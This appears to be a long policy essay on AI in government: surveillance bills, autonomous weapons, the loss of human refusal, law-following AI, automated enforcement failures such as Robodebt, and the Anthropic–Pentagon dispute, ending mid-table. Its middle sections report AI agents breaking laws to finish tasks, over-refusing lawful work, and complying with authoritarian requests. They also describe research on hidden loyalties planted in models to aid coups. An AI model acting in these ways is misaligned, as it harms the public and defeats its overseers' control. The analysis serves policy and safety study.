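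The bills cover only the Pentagon partly because their sponsors wanted to use the NDAA, which the armed services committees write, while other committees oversee the FBI and Homeland Security. The quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic also drew attention to the military. But the armed forces have less reason than the police or immigration officers to keep files on ordinary residents, so the bills regulate the department where a ban would change the least. Schiff's rule on help to other agencies fills part of this gap. A statute covering the whole government would fill the rest and stop agencies from passing a forbidden task to an agency outside the ban.

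Neither Slotkin's bill nor the Senate committee's section has an expiry date, although the committee described its section as "intended to be temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature". When Section 702 approached its deadline, the government had to ask Congress for permission to keep using that surveillance power, but with a ban on surveillance, it would only have to wait for the ban to expire. Congress could keep the definitions current by requiring a review every few years while the ban stayed in force.

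### Is the ban redundant, or harmful to defence?

Critics who say such a ban duplicates existing law can quote its sponsor. Senator Slotkin's office says in its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* that the surveillance clause "reinforces" protections already in the Constitution, FISA and the National Security Act. The Pentagon's spokesman has also called mass surveillance of Americans illegal. If both were right, the ban would impose no new limits on the department, which would be a weak reason to oppose it.

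They are only partly right, because no settled rule stops an agency from using AI to profile people from records it has bought, and Slotkin's bill would stop the Pentagon from doing so. The objection is much stronger against the Senate committee's clause, which mostly repeats existing prohibitions. Such a clause could even do some harm, since government lawyers could later argue in court that Congress considered AI analysis of Americans' data in 2026 and chose to allow whatever other laws did not prohibit.

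Writing an existing rule into a statute can still be worthwhile when the rule is only a policy, because a secretary can change a policy, such as the manual that protects First Amendment activity, without an act of Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Liang notes that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

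A ban on AI mass surveillance could hamper defence. Suppose a foreign spy works at a shipyard and nobody suspects anyone yet. AI could search the whole town's phone records for people who visit both the yard and a foreign consulate. Slotkin's bill would forbid that search, which might have caught the spy. Coons and Reed, who want the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly because China and Russia are doing so, write that human oversight is "not a brake on adoption". That may be true of weapons, but it does not address the searches a surveillance ban would prevent.

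Her bill could also obstruct work that threatens nobody's liberty. The Pentagon uses software to watch its own networks for intruders, which means monitoring the employees who log in. After a flood, soldiers might use AI to find survivors in drone footage. Both involve monitoring people in the United States without a specific reason to monitor each person, and the bill has no exception for consent, cybersecurity or rescue. Gillibrand's bill has exceptions for consent and cybersecurity. Congress could add all three without letting the Pentagon build files on a city's residents.

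The shipyard search, by contrast, is mass surveillance, so an exception for it would permit what the ban is meant to end. Investigators could still start with the yard's own access logs and the people already under suspicion, as they did before anyone sold phone location data. They would sometimes miss a spy, but the Army's Vietnam-era files on Americans show the risk of allowing such searches. The officials who kept those files also believed they were protecting the country.

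## What replaces the soldier or official who refuses an unlawful order?

To act on its files, a government needs people to make arrests, freeze bank accounts and guard public buildings, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Communist hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power and ordered the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Armed machines designed only to obey would have attacked, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

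Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the safeguard of human refusal, even in established democracies. Anyone who seized power in the past needed many helpers, who could refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. A leader could replace those helpers with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into the models the company sells, so that military robots pass every security test and later help to overthrow the government that bought them. A few insiders could also keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

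Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to write firm rules against such uses, auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and several parties to have access to the most capable systems. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through all of those functions.

AI agents also lack an official's reasons to fear the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) points out that a human official who breaks the law risks prison or a lawsuit, while an agent loyal only to its boss would hold back only if the boss might get into trouble. In the paper's example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine of a prisoner who insulted a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight never recovers. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue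 if the warden were an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune.

### When forces refused, and when they obeyed

The closest recent case in a democracy is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. His troops did not do so, and within about two and a half hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers met and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their jobs half-heartedly. A reluctant soldier can stall or pretend to misunderstand an order, but an AI system would do so reliably only if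 somebody had designed it to.

Refusing an order often fails to stop it. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, other officers led his troops into the city, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. In the United States, the Army agents who spied on Vietnam-era protesters mostly carried on without complaint until Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, exposed the programme in a magazine in 1970.

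These cases cannot show how often refusal protects people, because nobody can count the orders that leaders never gave for fear of refusal. They do suggest that refusal works better when more people refuse, since China's leaders could replace one general but Yoon could not replace a whole force in one night. A leader who needs 50 loyal people instead of 50,000 can pick each of them personally. Armies still need soldiers, and drones still need people to load and repair them, but a mechanic who never sees the target has less reason to refuse than a soldier who would have to shoot.

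### Who may use force at home

American law restricts armed force at home mainly by controlling who uses it. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers generally may not search or arrest civilians, although the military may lend equipment to the police. The act does not cover civilian agencies such as ICE, or the National Guard when a governor commands it.

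The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets a president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, when unrest makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of constitutional rights that their state fails to protect. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, and courts have since been reluctant to second-guess such decisions. A soldier who doubts that there is an insurrection therefore has little legal ground for refusing to deploy.

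Two recent rulings dealt with President Trump's attempts to use troops in American cities without invoking that act. In June 2025 he sent about 4,000 National Guard members and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. On 2 September Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops for crowd control and traffic blockades, though an appeals court put his order on hold. In *Trump v. Illinois*, on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the president deploy the Guard in Chicago while that case continued. Trump had relied on a statute for calling up the Guard when "regular forces" cannot execute the laws. The Court read those words as meaning the military, so the statute probably applies only where the military could lawfully enforce the law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, noted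 that the reasoning could lead presidents to use regular troops instead of the Guard.

None of these rules depends on whether a person holds the weapon. Suppose a president orders 200 armed drones to clear protesters from the square outside city hall in the imagined city. If the Army operates the drones, the Posse Comitatus Act restricts them as it would restrict soldiers. If the president has validly invoked the Insurrection Act, the Army may send drones wherever it could send soldiers. If Homeland Security operates the drones, the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply. Congress wrote these laws when any large use of force needed thousands of people, so it had no reason to require that people take part.

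Some states and cities regulate police robots and drones. In 2016 police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let their police use robots this way, then reversed themselves a week later after protests. They voted on the matter because a 2021 California law requires local elected officials to approve police use of military equipment, including drones and ground robots. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but not less lethal ones such as Tasers. These laws avoid disputes over how much a machine decides for itself. But North Dakota's law does not cover ground robots, and neither state can bind federal agencies.

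### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before the military fields them, and designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It could mean that a commander approves every shot, or that a commander chooses an area and an hour and lets the weapon find its own targets. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

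Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate, would forbid autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. It would also hold other uses of AI in these weapons to the January 2023 version of the directive, so the rewrite could not weaken the rules for them. But the defence secretary could waive the human judgment requirement for up to a year at a time by certifying that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent". Congress would be notified within five days but would not vote on the waiver.

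That measure of error does not account for the danger of obedience. If a commander orders an attack on peaceful protesters, a machine that carries it out has done exactly what the commander intended, while a soldier's refusal counts as an inconsistent result. The waiver also does not exclude weapons used inside the United States. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* (2026), Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, says that the bill does not define "appropriate" and that penalties for breaking such rules may be too weak to matter.

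Gillibrand's bill has a stronger safeguard, which would bar the Pentagon from fielding fully autonomous weapons until Congress passed a joint resolution approving them. But the bill exempts non-lethal, semi-autonomous and defensive systems, and an official could describe drones around a federal building as defensive.

Under the Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, human judgment requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a record of failures and near misses. Coons and Reed, whose bill the committee largely followed, describe the manual override as necessary until AI systems become about as reliable as manned ones. Dropping the override at that point makes sense if it exists to correct malfunctions, but not if it exists so that a person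 can refuse an order, because that need is greatest when the machines work perfectly.

The targeting records would help a court establish afterwards who ordered an attack. The committee would also require weapons to comply with international law, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy, but the list Liang quotes does not mention the Constitution or the Posse Comitatus Act. Its drafters seem to have had foreign battlefields in mind.

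### A domestic ban and an off switch

Amodei would ban both police and soldiers from using fully autonomous weapons at home. He accepts that democracies may need them against foreign enemies but sees no justification for using them against Americans. If the ban covered every federal agency, it would stop Homeland Security from sending autonomous drones to the square. Police would lose little, since they already work without such weapons. Bases and airports might need an exception for automated systems that shoot down incoming drones.

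"Fully" is hard to define. If software picks out 50 people in the square and an officer approves all 50 with one tap, a human has acted, so the weapon arguably falls outside the ban. One willing officer could then replace a platoon. A stronger law would require an officer to make a separate decision about each person and would limit how many armed machines one officer may control. It would also cover Tasers and tear gas, because a government can break up an opposition rally without killing anyone.

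Amodei also suggests that a court or legal review panel might be able to switch autonomous weapons off. Judges now depend on officials to obey their orders, but a switch could stop the weapons even if officials refused. However, a court might act too late, since Breyer ruled almost three months after troops reached Los Angeles, and drones could clear a square in minutes. An enemy who gained control of the switch could also disarm American forces during a war.

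Congress could reduce both problems by requiring a judge's permission before armed systems operate in the United States. These systems would not start without a short-lived electronic permit, while systems abroad would run without one. The executive would still own the machines and could try to remove the permit check, so outside inspectors would need regular access to them.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

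Amodei also suggests training the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar proposal for what they call law-following AI, agents that serve their users but refuse to break the law for them. They would bar agents from certain government roles unless the agents had demonstrated that they follow the law. Law-following agents could be more dependable than people, because a designer can give every copy the same disposition to refuse.

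An AI agent must first judge whether an order is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, much as federal judges predict how a state's highest court would decide an unsettled question of state law. The agent would have to ignore the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon, since neither makes an act legal. Prediction also works poorly for the many rules on the executive branch that courts are unlikely ever to consider.

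An agent that predicted how a country's courts would rule would have acted differently in Seoul and Beijing. South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so the agent should have recognised that dragging lawmakers out was illegal. In Beijing, the government had formally declared martial law and a military court convicted Xu for disobeying, so the agent would have sent in the troops.

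Law-following AI therefore protects people only as well as the law does. It might write the million paragraphs about the imagined city's residents, since no settled rule clearly forbids doing so. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which the paper notes is hard to attribute to a machine.

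Orders of doubtful legality are even harder to handle. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and soldiers who refuse one that isn't patently illegal risk a court-martial. An AI agent with the same presumption would carry out most doubtful orders, while one that refused at any sign of illegality would obstruct ordinary work. Congress could base the threshold for holding off on the potential harm. An agent might carry out a doubtful order whose effects could be reversed, such as an order to delay a payment, but wait for independent legal review before helping to detain or shoot anyone.

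Strict obedience to law has drawbacks too. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. An agent with that habit would hinder people who resist a bad government.

### Who decides what the law means?

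Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 that office told the CIA that waterboarding would not violate the law against torture, advice it later withdrew. An AI agent that had to accept such opinions would have helped with the interrogations. If Congress told AI agents to disregard such opinions, a president could argue that Congress had intruded on executive power, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open. They also warn against letting one judge change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once, and suggest sending disputes first to panels of district judges chosen at random from across the country.

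Developers would also influence how agents apply the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that designers must choose whether an agent follows a law's text or its purpose, and how strictly. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, an essay and test from March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall sets out the democratic objection that private companies should not dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable. This objection is strong against refusals based on a company's own values, but weaker when an agent refuses because of a statute, since elected legislators wrote the rule. Congress could weaken it further by setting the main principles of interpretation itself and requiring public tests of how agents apply them.

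A government could also shape a model's refusals to suit itself. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested models with political requests that were identical except for the country concerned. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request was about China, and they resisted organising even peaceful pro-government rallies. The experiments show that a model's refusals can follow the political priorities of the state where its developer works, but not whether regulation, training data or the developers' own choices caused this.

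### Do today's models refuse?

Public tests use invented requests, so they give only indirect evidence about how a model would behave inside an army or agency. Hall gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When he asked for routine changes to software whose code plainly showed an authoritarian purpose, all five models helped almost every time. GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial recognition system for identifying protest organisers, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose.

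The coding result is the more worrying one for government work, because an official can divide an unlawful programme into small tasks. One agent might clean the address list, another schedule the vans and a third draft the detention forms. An agent that sees only its own task cannot judge whether the whole operation is legal, however well it knows the law.

Developers can improve these results. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors. But training on the test makes a good score less informative, and the newsletter calls for new scenarios that developers have not seen.

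Agencies can also undo some of this training with the standing instructions they give a model. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction greatly increased models' authoritarian tendencies, and only two of 17 models were robust to it. Even without such instructions, agents often break the law to finish a task. The Dutch non-profit Aithos tested 12 models on parts of the EU's AI Act, and the best, a version of Claude Opus, complied in only 54% of cases (Desmarais, 2026, *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds*).

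Military buyers have reason to dislike refusals, because a commander may need an answer about when troops may fire or how to treat detainees. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military use, counts a refusal as a failure for this reason. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found little relationship between how often a model refused and how well it followed the law of war when it answered. An agency could therefore buy a model that refuses to answer many lawful questions and still recommends unlawful strikes. If Congress required law-following AI in government, testers would need to check whether each refusal was legally correct. Their tests would need to use the agency's own instructions and include unlawful plans split into ordinary-looking tasks.

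## What rights should a person have when the government uses AI against them?

Governments can coerce people without weapons by stopping their benefits, auditing their businesses, cancelling their visas, fining them or referring them for prosecution. The number of these actions an agency could take used to depend on how many staff it had. In 2025 the State Department said it was reviewing more than 55 million visa holders for possible deportation violations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge rules State Department can't deny visas using Trump travel ban*. At ten minutes a file, that review would take 4,600 officers a year. With AI, a small office could read every file and draft a letter to everyone whose records contained a discrepancy.

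Official inquiries in the Netherlands and Australia have investigated what happened when agencies pursued people in bulk with much simpler software.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Before the current benefits law took effect in 2005, the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the authority had to operate like a machine to handle so many payments, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

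In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits with fake addresses, and ministers demanded a harder line on fraud. The tax authority used a risk model that learned from past correct and incorrect applications and weighed several dozen indicators. One was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory. The model only selected applications for staff to check by hand. Much of the damage came from what officials did to parents next:

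- A missing signature could cost a family its whole allowance for the year, even though the money had already gone to the childcare provider.
- If officials thought a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan. The parent had to repay everything within 24 months or risk losing a car or a home.
- When officials suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, they stopped the allowances of its clients as a group, sometimes without warning and before investigating any individual parent.

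Parents who objected waited a long time for an answer from people who were not independent of those who had made the decision. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, even though the law did not require it and the government's own lawyer had advised in 2009 that each case be judged on its merits. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), held all three branches of government responsible for failing to protect people.

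By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation. The government had recognised 43,753 as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These awards total nearly €1.8 billion. DutchNews.nl reported in *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021) that more than 1,100 children of affected parents went into care between 2015 and 2020, but that figure does not show how many would have gone anyway.

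In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated as victims were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had compensated parents whose allowance stopped without a letter giving them a chance to respond, and it chose to believe those who said no letter had come. The tax authority's records showed that many of them had received one. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not estimate the number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, at most about 24,000 of the compensated parents were real victims, which is still a large number.

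### Robodebt

People on welfare in Australia had to report their income every fortnight. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and raised a debt if the result differed from what they had reported, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages his yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it treats him as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing.

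According to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, the Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

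The letters did not explain how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they did not include a phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department told people to submit payslips and bank statements instead. LSJ, a legal magazine, noted that this shifted the burden of proof onto recipients.

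A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. A modern AI model could have read the man's payslips and seen that he had lost his job. But better software would not have made the department explain itself or prove its case, and it would have let the department pursue many more people.

### Visas and social media

The United Auto Workers and two other unions are suing the US State Department, Homeland Security and other agencies in a case filed in October 2025. Their complaint, published by EFF (2026), alleges that the government uses AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views it disfavours, and threatens immigration enforcement to suppress dissent.

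On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions could sue and that the case could go ahead. EFF, which represents the unions, announced the ruling as a victory. The judge has not decided whether the alleged programme is lawful. By mid-November the court had granted no relief, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *UAW v. United States Department of State*.

Other courts have limited what the government may do with the results. In January 2026 Judge Young, who had found the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars unconstitutional, set that policy aside. He also gave members of two academic associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court put that part of his order on hold, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. In July another judge temporarily stopped the government from denying or revoking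 visas because of certain technology research. Neither order ended the screening. The government still reviews the online presence of most applicants for temporary visas and has extended these reviews to more visa categories, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen.

### One error in a thousand

Most of the people an accurate AI system flags can still be innocent. Suppose a system checks 300 million people for signs that they finance terrorism, and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people. If nobody has committed the offence, it wrongly flags 300,000 people. If some have, and it flags them all, the share of flagged people who are guilty depends on how common the offence is.

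| Guilty people among 300 million | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 300,000 | 1% |
| 300,000 | About 300,000 | 50% |
| 3 million | 297,000 | 91% |

In the first row, the agency could truthfully call its system 99.9% accurate even though 99 of every 100 people it flagged were innocent. An official who hears "99.9%" will probably assume that nearly everyone flagged is guilty.

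A second check with the same error rate would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 300,000 to about 300, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But the mistakes are often related. If the system flagged a man because a database mixed up his records with his cousin's, an official who consults the same database will make the same mistake.

Agencies need to measure how many of the people they flag are guilty. Dutch tax officials assumed that 80% of the parents in suspect groups were in the wrong, and the first inquiry found no figures to support this. A statute could require an agency to investigate a random sample of a few hundred flagged people and publish the results before acting against anyone else on the basis of a flag.

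### Five rights

One woman in the imagined city loses her disability payments because a model classified her movements as inconsistent with her claim. The model used data showing her phone at a gym on 38 mornings, but she was there for her son's swimming lessons.

A right to notice would entitle a person to a letter saying that an AI system had flagged them, which records it used, and how and when they could respond. The agency should also have to keep proof that the letter arrived. Such proof would have prevented much of the Dutch dispute over compensation. In a criminal investigation, notice could wait until the government acted, so that suspects didn't have time to destroy evidence.

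She would also need reasons specific enough to dispute, such as "your phone was at a gym on 38 mornings" rather than "your risk score was high". The Robodebt commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language and to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, according to Hamilton (2023). But a language model can write a convincing justification for almost any decision, even if the system flagged her for a different reason. The law should therefore hold the agency to the reasons it gives, and restore her payments if those reasons are wrong.

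Access to the evidence would let the woman check the location records and see where the agency got them. Software companies may object that their methods are trade secrets. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim over performance scores from a secret algorithm, because the teachers had no way to verify the scores. The UNSW Allens Hub (2023), an Australian research centre, also argued that the agency should bear the burden of proof. Otherwise the woman might have to prove what she was doing on 38 mornings last year.

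Human review helps only if the reviewer can reverse the decision. In Australia, reviewers of some automated decisions can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again, according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026). Reviewers also need an open mind. The Dutch case workers doubted that parents had acted in good faith, so human involvement did little to help the parents. Agencies could publish how often reviewers overturn decisions. If independent tests found that 10% of decisions were wrong and reviewers reversed only 0.1%, Congress would know that the reviewers were mostly approving whatever the system produced.

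A hearing before payments stop would matter most to someone who needs the money for rent. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government cut off welfare. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court weighed the harm to the recipient, the risk of error and the cost to the government, and let the government stop disability payments before a full hearing. The woman would therefore probably have no constitutional right to a full hearing before her payments stop. She could argue that *Mathews* relied partly on the reliability of doctors' reports, and that guesses from phone locations are much less reliable.

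Congress could give her that right by statute. The government would lose some money by paying ineligible people until their hearings, but an agency could not stop payments faster than it could hear cases. That would restore some of the limit that staff numbers used to impose.

The ACLU of Northern California's *How Policymakers Can Make Sure AI Protects Civil Rights* goes further, arguing that governments should never trust AI with high-stakes decisions in policing, criminal justice or immigration. Such a rule would avoid the difficulty of checking a model's reasoning, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI. The five rights should therefore apply to all automated decisions.

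Even a scandal does not guarantee reform. The Australian government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In April 2026, Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that the promised legal framework still did not exist, while the government was introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability services.

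### A right to equal AI

A person who knows the case against her must still be able to answer it. A tax agency's AI could go through ten years of a shopkeeper's receipts and produce a 90-page case overnight, and an accountant might need weeks to reply. The right that Amodei proposes, to AI at least as capable as the government's, would narrow that gap. He suggests three legal routes to it, which would protect different people:

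- The Administrative Procedure Act governs how federal agencies make decisions. It already lets people bring a lawyer when an agency summons them, so Congress could add a right to AI advice. This would not cover states or cities.
- Due process covers state and federal action, including civil cases. But the Supreme Court held in 2011 that it does not always guarantee a lawyer even to someone facing jail in a civil case, so judges are unlikely to guarantee AI soon. A more helpful precedent is *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), which required the state to give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when his sanity was in dispute.
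- The Sixth Amendment guarantees a lawyer in criminal prosecutions. A court might decide that a lawyer without AI cannot defend someone effectively against prosecutors who have it. Deportation, benefits and tax audits are generally civil matters, so this would not help the people in most of the cases above.

A statute covering all federal actions would be the most practical choice, and states could pass their own.

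Basic advice should be cheap. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reading a 1,000-page file and drafting a 20,000-token reply would cost about $6.40, which the agency could pay as part of the cost of bringing a case. But a government could spend $10,000 running the same model hundreds of times on one file to find its best argument. Giving the person access to the same model would then do little to put the two sides on equal terms unless the person also had a comparable budget.

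Capability is also hard to compare. General test scores do not show which model is better at disability law, and an agency may have trained its model on thousands of past cases. The simplest rule would give the person the same version of the model that the agency uses, with the same records and tools. But a model that wrongly flagged the woman might repeat its mistake when advising her, so she should be able to choose a different one. The law would also have to keep the agency from seeing her conversations with whichever model she uses.

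Classified models are a harder problem, because the government will not let a defendant use one at home. A security-cleared lawyer could use it for the defendant in a secure room. Alternatively, Congress could forbid the government to use any model in a case that the other side cannot match. This would fit Amodei's wording, which compares the person's AI with what the government "is allowed to use". A ban would be easier to apply, but it would have to cover the investigation too. Otherwise, prosecutors could use a classified model to find a lead and then build the case with ordinary tools.

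Better advice would have helped many Robodebt victims, because a competent adviser could have shown that averaging their income did not prove a debt. It would have done much less for Dutch parents before October 2019, while the highest court still upheld the rule that ruined them. People also need human help. The second Dutch inquiry recommended a right to personal contact with officials and easier access to legal aid. A government might be tempted to cut legal aid once everyone had an AI adviser.

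### When the government catches every breach

Legislators often set penalties assuming that most breaches will go unpunished. Suppose a driver slightly exceeds the speed limit on 300 trips a year, and police catch her once and fine her $200. If cameras and AI caught her every time, she would owe $60,000 for the same driving. To keep her yearly total at $200, the legislature would have to cut the fine to about 67 cents.

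The Dutch allowance had a similar flaw. According to a proposal for an anti-fraud project, most childminder centres had inaccuracies in their contracts or timesheets. If officials had checked every centre's records and taken back a year's allowance for each error, they could have ruined a large share of the families who used childminders.

Detecting every breach also gives officials more power to choose whom to target. If AI finds a violation in almost everyone's tax or visa records, an official can pursue the government's critics and ignore everyone else. Each case might be sound on its own, since the critics did break a rule.

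But automated enforcement can be fairer than patchy enforcement, which lets officials choose whom to punish. A police officer who stops one speeding driver in 300 may choose by race, while a camera that fines every speeding driver treats a senator and a student alike. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists greater accuracy and consistency among the possible benefits of automation. Influential people who keep getting fined may also press legislators to repeal a bad rule.

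But automation does not guarantee even treatment. The Dutch tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, yet in 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The benefits of even enforcement also depend on the agency acting on every breach it finds or a random selection of them.

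Before an agency automates enforcement, legislators should therefore reduce the penalties, add a hardship clause and require a warning for a first minor breach. They should also make the agency keep a record of everyone its AI flagged, including those the agency did not pursue. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who allege selective prosecution by race must offer evidence that the government did not prosecute similar people of other races before they can demand its files. Defendants rarely have such evidence, but an AI system's records could name thousands of people who broke the same rule and faced no action.

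## Should AI companies be able to limit what governments do with their models?

An AI company can set its own limits on government use without waiting for Congress, but it may lose government business by doing so. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its contract bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By late November 2026, one federal court had found most of the government's response illegal, while another had upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude.

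### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. The company's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always excluded the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

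In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei was concerned that the law lagged behind AI surveillance, and he also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

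On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a likely saboteur and the second that it is essential to national security.

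Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

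The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo Michael wrote on 2 March warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes.

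| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
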